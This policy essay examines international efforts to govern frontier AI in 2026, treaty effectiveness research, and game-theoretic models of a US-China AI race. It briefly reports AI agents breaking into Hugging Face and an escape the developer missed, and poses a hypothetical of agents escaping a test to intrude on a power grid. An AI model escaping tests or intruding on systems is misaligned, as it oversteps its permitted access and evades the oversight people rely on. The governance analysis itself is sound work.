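The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members who assess research on AI's risks and benefits, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments and others exchange views. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make rules or inspect companies.

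The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). The panel can tell governments that safeguards are failing, but it cannot compel a company to hand over test results or incident logs, so its evidence will be only as good as what developers publish or volunteer.

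The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, now openly disagree about whether the UN should do more. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", The Irish Times reports. He also criticized "exclusive small circles", a reference to Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western chip and AI supply chains less dependent on China.

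Fu's words commit China to very little. A framework based on consensus would let China block any provision it disliked, and Fu did not offer to open Chinese laboratories to inspectors. Still, China has left room for negotiation at the UN, while the United States has said it does not want to negotiate there. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than either and said states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, modelled on the approach to climate change.

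### What the middle powers want

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the most ambitious of the recent texts, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It lists 22 first signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

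The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expert help and trusted evaluations. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's capabilities cross certain thresholds. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

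The Call does not create a new agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to negotiate these. The leaders also addressed their demand for "mandatory" tests to companies, but only governments can make tests mandatory. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a global accord would take years. He argued that the EU and the United States could already act against developers by enforcing existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion.

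The larger weakness is the absence of the countries that did not sign. They include the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, as well as Britain and France. India, Japan and South Korea also stayed out, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). India has argued that AI rules must not make permanent the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. It belongs to Pax Silica but has not joined WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation.

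Some signatories have been cautious too. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, his AI minister pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses*).

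Several of these governments had also just endorsed a text with a conflicting aim. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. On 2 September all the members, including China and Russia, backed the resulting Carolina Principles. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes them as non-binding guidelines that favour separate rules for each sector, advise against new AI regulators, and call for governments to consider the downsides of delaying new products.

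As G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye supported these principles, and nineteen days later they supported a call to explore a new international institution. China also backed the principles before asking for a global governance framework. The two positions are just about compatible, since advice against new national regulators need not rule out an international body. Signing both was also easy because neither imposes an obligation. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, supported more innovation but insisted on close international coordination against new threats, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

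G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit at Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, so there is no result yet. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a main priority.

France led a separate effort, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, on 9 November. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the list released by the Canadian prime minister's office includes six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Some press reports add Japan, which is not on that list. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

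The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Signatories will also work on a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. That would be useful because each developer currently describes its risks in its own way. The agreement also includes American developers, even though their government rejects global governance.

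But the French government's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content, but it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His view fits Bovens's definition of accountability, since the companies have promised to explain themselves but no named body has the job of questioning them.

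### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their Washington summit in September 2026, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had spent about eight hours in preparatory talks.

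The summit produced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI in its statement. Trump played down the talks afterwards, telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot."

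Neither government has publicly explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

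Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Once Chinese engineers notice, officials in Beijing must decide whether the intrusion is an accident or an attack. If they use the channel, the person who answers in Washington has to know what the agents are and be able to reach the company. That person may know nothing about the escape. The company may have missed it, as OpenAI did in July, and no federal law yet requires developers in general to report such incidents to the US government. Even if Washington identifies the company, no published rule requires the US government to tell Beijing which model was involved, order the company to stop the agents, or confirm that they have stopped. Beijing would have to decide how much to trust an unverified explanation.

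The Tribune contrasts this with the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, which was set up when both sides understood what a nuclear incident was. But that agreement did not define an emergency either. It specified the equipment and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. A loose definition of "incident" may therefore be tolerable, and even useful if it encourages early calls. A lack of trained staff who can reach both the leadership and the laboratories would be a more serious defect.

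Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, he instead told the American broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times. This account comes from the American side only.

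Bessent described the agreement in two very different ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. That would require human involvement even when an air defence system fires on incoming missiles within seconds or a drone picks its own target. He then said that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, which would let both systems act on their own if a person had approved the wider operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute. Neither version limits what kind of AI the two countries may build.

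## How well have treaties worked in other fields?

No AI treaty is in force, so evidence on what one could achieve has to come from other fields. Treaties on trade and finance have mostly had their intended effects. Most other treaties that researchers have measured have not, although a few, such as those on the ozone layer and chemical weapons, have achieved a great deal.

### What the statistics show

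In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues at York University in Toronto published the first study to pool the statistical research on treaties of every kind. Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. Of these, 82 had enough data to combine. They contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties, each with more than two member countries. The team found a serious risk of bias in just two of the 82 studies.

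The estimates concerned outcomes as different as trade, child labour and health, so the researchers converted them to a common scale, the Z-statistic, as Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. A Z-statistic is normally the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For example, an estimate that a treaty raised trade by 6%, with a standard error of 2 points, has a Z-statistic of 3, while an estimate that a treaty cut child labour by 3%, with a standard error of 3 points, has a Z-statistic of 1. The researchers pooled the converted results for each field, then tested whether treaty features, such as penalties for violations, were associated with better results.

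Only the trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, increased foreign direct investment. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar treaty for lowering trade barriers, was also associated with lower rates of child labour. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security, the team found no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

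Outside trade and finance, the team compared four ways of holding governments to a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by fewer governments also tended to do better, perhaps because each additional government wants to weaken something. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force, so the negotiations themselves may change what governments do. If so, the Council of Europe's AI convention may already have had much of its influence on the governments that signed it but have not ratified it.

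The data support a weaker conclusion than the "Not really" Poirier gives in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* A field where treaties show no measurable effect may contain treaties that failed, treaties that nobody has studied well, and good and bad ones that cancel out. Z-statistics add to the problem because, as usually defined, they depend on the precision of an estimate as well as the size of the effect. A tiny effect measured across thousands of trade records can score higher than a large one in thirty countries. This may make trade treaties look more effective by comparison, since governments keep better records of imports than of torture.

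The finding on enforcement rests on very little evidence. By Yun's count, two of the five environmental treaties in the study had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did. The study's evidence on enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from just two treaties. If those two worked for some other reason, such as cheap alternatives to a pollutant, the statistics would still make the penalties look effective. In trade and finance, 11 of the 20 treaties had no enforcement mechanism, yet treaties in that field did well overall.

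In a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers did at least plan to compare treaties by field and by enforcement before they had results, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance pattern afterwards. But even penalties that governments use often, such as economic sanctions, are not well understood. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (2025), which pooled 37 studies, notes that after almost four decades of work, researchers still disagree about what makes sanctions succeed.

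The study is also a weak guide to arms control. Security treaties share those 28 places with three other fields, and many of them exist to prevent a nuclear war between rival powers. No such war has ever happened, with or without a treaty. Some readers have overstated the findings. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist.

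The effects of treaties are also hard to measure because countries choose which ones to join. *Causal Inference, International Law, and Maritime Disputes* discusses data in which 164 states had ratified the UN's law of the sea convention, but only 47 had made an optional declaration accepting binding settlement of disputes. If those 47 resolve more of their disputes peacefully, the declaration may be the cause, or peaceful states may be more willing to make one.

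Political scientists debated this long before Hoffman's study. Beth Simmons had found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting foreign payments tended to keep it. Jana von Stein objected that these governments were already likely to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replies that a treaty can attract willing governments and still constrain them after they join, and argues that this selection explains little of the difference between the two sets of results. A treaty may therefore be useful even if willing states join first, but its members' behaviour alone does not show how much effect it has.

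### Do states keep their promises, or only make easy ones?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments generally mean to keep their treaties. They do not claim to have measured this and doubt that anyone could. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its border with Jordan, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

Their argument is based on how governments work. A state need not join a treaty that goes against its interests, and it can use the long negotiations to remove terms it cannot accept. Once the treaty is in force, officials follow it because bureaucracies work by following rules, and because nobody has time to keep reassessing whether each obligation is still worthwhile. Breaking a treaty also does a state more harm than taking the same action when no treaty forbids it. If the Soviet Union had built a missile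 defence system when no treaty prohibited it, the United States would have responded militarily or politically. Building one in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have damaged relations between the two countries on every subject.

When states fall short of their treaty obligations, Chayes and Chayes usually blame ambiguous treaty language, a lack of money or staff, or changed economic and social conditions rather than bad faith. They therefore recommend better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes them as calling the effort to put sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time".

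In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance with treaties is high but think it proves little, because governments choose what to promise. They compare states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. They care more about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

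Suppose every country would cut some kind of pollution by 4% without a treaty. Treaty A requires a 5% cut and every member complies, but the treaty's effect is only one percentage point. Treaty B requires a 50% cut. Half of its members comply, and the other half ignore it and cut 4% as planned. The average cut is 27%, so Treaty B has an effect of 23 points despite 50% compliance. An AI treaty that only required the largest developers to publish a safety framework would be close to Treaty A, because California already requires this of most of the leading American developers.

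Now suppose that Treaty A attracted only countries that already planned to cut 4%, while the countries that stayed out planned to cut nothing. A researcher who compares members with outsiders will find a gap of five points and credit the treaty with five times its real effect. The same comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. If repressive governments sign a human rights treaty for show, its members may look worse than outsiders even if the treaty did no harm.

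Treaty B has its own weakness. The members that cut 50% bear a burden that the others do not, and they may not accept this for long. Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to show why. Both gain if they lower their tariffs together, but each gains more if it keeps its own tariffs high while the other lowers them. If one cheats, the other can suspend the deal for a while. This threat deters cheating only if the cheater would lose at least as much from the suspension as it gained by cheating.

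As the agreed tariff cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so deeper agreements need heavier punishments. In an example from Downs and colleagues, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if a cheater loses the deal for two periods, but even a threat to end the deal for good cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the values they chose, and they admit that it is hard to tell how many real treaties involve this kind of temptation.

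Some treaty violations have been deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Ambiguous wording is unlikely to explain these differences. The United States apparently failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

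Trade rules also became stricter as countries promised more. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT. The World Trade Organization, which took over from GATT in 1995, set deadlines for disputes and made permission to retaliate almost automatic. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have agreed to such deep cuts in trade barriers without stricter enforcement. The system has since weakened because the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which left the appeals body unable to hear cases from December 2019.

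Both sides of the dispute can cite the rules on oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner complied. An inspector can check a ship's tanks in port much more easily than its discharges at sea, which supports what Chayes and Chayes say about transparency. But a port could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and Downs and colleagues consider this just as important.

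They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still focus on enforcement because governments know more about designing penalties than about bringing about useful inventions.

### Three pairs of treaties

The treaties in each pair below addressed similar problems with different results. They differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

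| Agreement | Who checks? | What does a breach cost? | Substitutes | Earlier national action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Governments report; scientists also measure the air | Possible loss of treaty privileges, including trade in the chemicals | Available or in development | US ban on most CFC spray cans (1978) | Nearly all the chemicals phased out |
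| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | Governments report; experts review the figures | A deeper cut in the next period, which a country could avoid | Expensive for most uses of fossil fuels | Carbon taxes in a few countries | Global emissions kept rising |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspectorate | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where five powers have a veto | Other weapons | US gave up biological weapons in 1969 | The Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme |
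| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | International inspectors | Loss of voting rights, trade limits or referral to the UN | Other weapons | Congress ordered most US stocks destroyed in 1985 | Declared stocks destroyed; some states hid or used others |
| US-Russian nuclear limits with inspections (1987 to 2020) | Each side inspects the other; satellites | The other side may rearm | Nuclear weapons the treaties did not cover | No law requiring cuts | Deep cuts |
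| US-Russian nuclear limits without inspections (2020 to 2026) | Satellites, and data exchanges until 2023 | The other side may rearm | Nuclear weapons the treaty did not cover | No law requiring cuts | Limits roughly held until the treaty expired |

The Montreal Protocol controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98% of them worldwide. Downs and colleagues are more skeptical, citing two analyses from 1994, one of which concluded that the protocol only formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. National law was part of the reason they were prepared. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, after scientists warned about the ozone layer, and manufacturers switched to other propellants. American chemical companies had therefore already lost a major market when the treaty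 talks began, and had good reason to want similar rules for their foreign competitors.

But the sceptics were judging only the treaty's first few years. Manufacturers kept finding new uses for CFCs in refrigerators and foams after the American ban, and the original protocol required only a 50% cut. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990 and brought it forward in 1992, as substitutes improved. They also created a fund to help poorer countries switch, and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* attributes the success to this mix of binding commitments, regular reporting, incentives and penalties. Cheap substitutes made the mix much easier to accept, but the later tightening makes it unlikely that states were only promising what they would have done anyway.

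The protocol has also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about 25% since 2012. They detected the increase by measuring the gas in the air, without entering factories, and traced it to East Asia. Investigators found illegal production and use in China's foam industry, and the Chinese authorities then cracked down nationwide.

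The Kyoto Protocol set targets for industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels. The United States signed but never ratified, China and India had no limits, and Canada withdrew when it was far from meeting its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a deeper cut in the next period, but it could escape this by refusing a new target. The countries that stayed met their targets, some by buying credits from others and some because their Soviet-era factories had closed.

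Kyoto's drafters had a much harder task than Montreal's. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell the replacements, whereas nearly every industry used fossil fuels. The 2015 Paris Agreement got countries to join by letting each set its own target, but this also let them promise very little. Countries can also leave, as the United States did on 27 January 2026 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*).

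The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little a ban may achieve when nobody can check whether countries comply. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Inspections would have been difficult in any case, since a laboratory that develops vaccines can look much like one that develops weapons.

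The convention's definition has lasted better. It bans any biological agent that has no peaceful justification, rather than listing specific agents, so it can cover organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that none of the main biosecurity treaties mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally read international law as applying regardless of the technology used.

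The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent organisation whose inspectors visit weapons sites and chemical plants. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in 2023. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks eight years before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty does not deserve all the credit, but the American law does not explain why Russia destroyed its even larger declared stockpile. Inspectors have had less success with weapons that governments do not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the weapons it declared, but international investigators concluded that it later carried out further chemical attacks. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

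Early nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union required little of either side. Downs and colleagues report that the first, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers, and the second, in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. Later treaties required much more. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated that whole class of missiles, and the 1991 START treaty cut warheads by about 40%. Neither treaty contained penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that the cuts were due in large part to the end of the Soviet system, which would have changed both sides' plans even without the treaties.

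Inspections may still have helped, because neither side wanted to scrap its missiles without knowing that the other was doing the same. The two rivals inspected each other. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, an international organisation does the inspecting instead, as Dai notes.

The last of these agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The limits roughly held for almost six years without inspections. Both sides had years of earlier inspection data and could still count missile silos and bombers by satellite. But satellites cannot show how many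 warheads a missile carries, so when American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, they could no longer check.

### Which of these cases is AI like?

In some ways frontier AI resembles CFCs. A few companies train the most capable models, and a few make the chips. Some governments have already passed laws, which gives the companies under them a reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors, as the spray-can ban did. But nothing can replace frontier AI the way other propellants replaced CFCs, so a country that gave it up would lose much of the benefit it provides.

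How much this matters depends on what a treaty requires. A rule requiring developers to test models before release would be like the ballast tank rule, which made tankers more expensive but let owners keep running them. A treaty that capped or halted the development of more capable models would be much closer to Kyoto. Each country would bear the losses from its own restraint while the whole world shared the benefits, so the countries with the most to give up would have the strongest reason to stay out.

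AI also shares the main difficulty of biological weapons, because the same laboratory and often the same model can serve peaceful and hostile purposes. Dangerous AI does not release a gas that foreign scientists can measure in the atmosphere. But large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a few flasks, so outsiders might be able to count data centres as they count missile silos. Finding out what the chips are doing would need other methods, just as counting the warheads inside a missile does. A government also cannot destroy copied weights as reliably as it can destroy a stock of nerve gas.

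Trade restrictions could help enforce an AI treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted sales of CFCs to countries outside the treaty, and members of an AI treaty could do the same with advanced chips. A country that refused to join or broke the rules would then lose access to chips it wanted, without a world court having to fine it. This would work only if the countries that supply the chips joined. It would also become less effective as China learned to make better chips, or as developers found ways to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

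## Would rival states keep an agreement to restrain AI?

Two rival states would keep an agreement to restrain AI if each expected to lose more than it gained by cheating. A state could expect this because others would probably catch and punish it, or because its leaders had come to think that winning the race was itself dangerous. Even then, each state would need some confidence that the other would keep its word. The United States and China do not clearly meet any of these conditions today.

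### Why both states race

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their frontier AI developers or to race, and each government scores the possible outcomes by how good it thinks they would be for its country. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily, neglect safety and end up roughly level. If one races while the other restrains, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 0.

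If a government expects its rival to hold back on AI, it scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If it expects its rival to race, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use the same scores at one stage of their argument in *Against racing to AGI*, but warn that only the order of the scores means much. The percentages below therefore illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates.

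If inspectors catch a cheater with probability p and the other state then imposes a penalty worth F points, cheating on a state that keeps its word yields 4 − pF points on average. Honesty yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice when pF is greater than 1. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 50% if F is 2, or 25% if F is 4. If F is less than 1, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

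The penalty, most obviously economic sanctions, also has to come in time, because a state that had already gained a decisive military lead could ignore it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond even to small violations, but they found few concrete proposals for it. They also discuss a proposal for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. This would not need a court, but a government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project might bomb it and start a war.

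### When winning is dangerous

Leaders may also fear losing control of the AI they are racing to build. Suppose they think a state racing alone has an 80% chance of gaining the full 4 points and a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, a disaster scored at −6. The expected score for racing alone is then 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. The other scores stay the same.

| One state's choice | Score if the other restrains | Score if the other races |
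|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning looks safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning looks dangerous | 2 | 1 |

A government that is sure its rival will restrain now prefers restraint, by 3 to 2. Mutual restraint is stable even without a penalty, because neither side gains by cheating. But mutual racing is stable too, since a government that expects its rival to race still prefers 1 to 0. The choice depends on q, the probability it gives to its rival restraining:

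- Restraint pays 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q.
- Racing pays 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

Restraint is better when 3q is greater than 1 + q, that is, when q is above 50%. At 60%, restraint has an expected value of 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, restraint has an expected value of 1.2 and racing 1.4, so a government will race even though it thinks winning is dangerous and would prefer that nobody raced. This is called a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma.

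Penalties can reduce how much trust the states need, but they do not remove the need for it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 with certain detection cuts the reward for cheating from 4 to 2, which turns the game into the trust dilemma. If a lone cheater in the trust dilemma expects to lose half a point, the confidence each state needs that the other will comply falls from 50% to 40%.

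*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how likely disaster must seem before leaders prefer restraint. If winning is worth W, disaster does harm D and mutual restraint counts as zero, the chance of disaster must exceed W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also finds that a chance of disaster of about 10% is enough to remove the incentive to defect. It assumes that leaders value winning at 1.5 times the existing balance of power and that the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. In a rough version of the calculation, where defeat and disaster both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13. An 11% chance of disaster reduces that to 1, the value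 of the existing balance. But if leaders value winning at three times the existing balance, the chance of disaster has to reach 56% to remove the incentive. Nobody has measured how much leaders value winning, so these results are only weakly reassuring.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state can be ahead of the other. They assume that a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. In one version of the model, where the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But mutual racing is also stable until catastrophe is almost nine times as bad, so the two states still have to trust each other. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races, because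 cutting corners on safety is the trailing state's best chance of catching up.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe. Dung is one of the seven, so the two papers are not independent.

Other models give less reason to expect restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely, so states are no more willing to wait when the catastrophe would be worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, holding fire keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, whereas losing control of AI is a later one.

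The hopeful and pessimistic models differ on whether one state's restraint makes the other more likely to restrain itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because a state that races convinces its rival that it must race too. An agreement is meant to create this link by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's.

### Can a national law reassure a rival?

If a state's restraint depends on its confidence that its rival will also hold back, a domestic law that the rival can observe might increase that confidence. Suppose Beijing thinks it only 40% likely that Washington will restrain its developers. Congress then limits the largest training runs and funds inspectors, who publicly stop an American project. If Beijing raises its estimate to 65%, its expected payoff is 1.95 from restraint and 1.65 from racing, so it should restrain its developers too. The law is more convincing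 than a speech because American companies have to give something up.

But this works only if Beijing already thinks that winning is dangerous. If it does not, being more certain of American restraint only makes it more certain of getting 4 instead of 3. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, evidently expects Beijing to see it this way. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes her as saying that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down."

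To reassure a rival, a national law would also have to restrain AI development. The safety plans that California's SB 53 requires give a rival useful information but no reason to think American AI will advance more slowly. The FRONTIER Act could stop a project, but only in an emergency. Chinese officials could not learn from either text whether a secret military programme was going ahead, and they would know that a later Congress could repeal the FRONTIER Act.

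### What Washington and Beijing want

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Mint's *America versus China*. His adviser David Sacks says that China has "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he said in September, "We don't have trust and we can't verify." In the game's terms, Sacks thinks that both q and p are close to zero. If he is right, the United States should race even if winning is dangerous.

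Trump also treats the American lead as a reason not to cooperate. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large lead is instead a reason to cooperate, because the leading state risks less by pausing. But the American lead may not be large. Mint cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, 4.4 months behind the top American proprietary ones. Rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Trump also seems to see little danger in winning. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" in November, though with "some bad elements" that need watching.

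The claim that China has rejected a slowdown comes from Sacks, and Chinese statements have been more favorable to cooperation. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which cites the Chinese state news agency. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, has called for more dialogue. But neither offered a slowdown, and China has accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

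Beijing may also fear different things from Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Week, says that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat. American companies use AI to build better AI, which makes a loss of control easier to imagine, while Chinese companies have less computing power and think that point is a long way off. Chan says Beijing worries more that AI could help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits, but if Washington alone feared winning the race, Beijing would still want to race.

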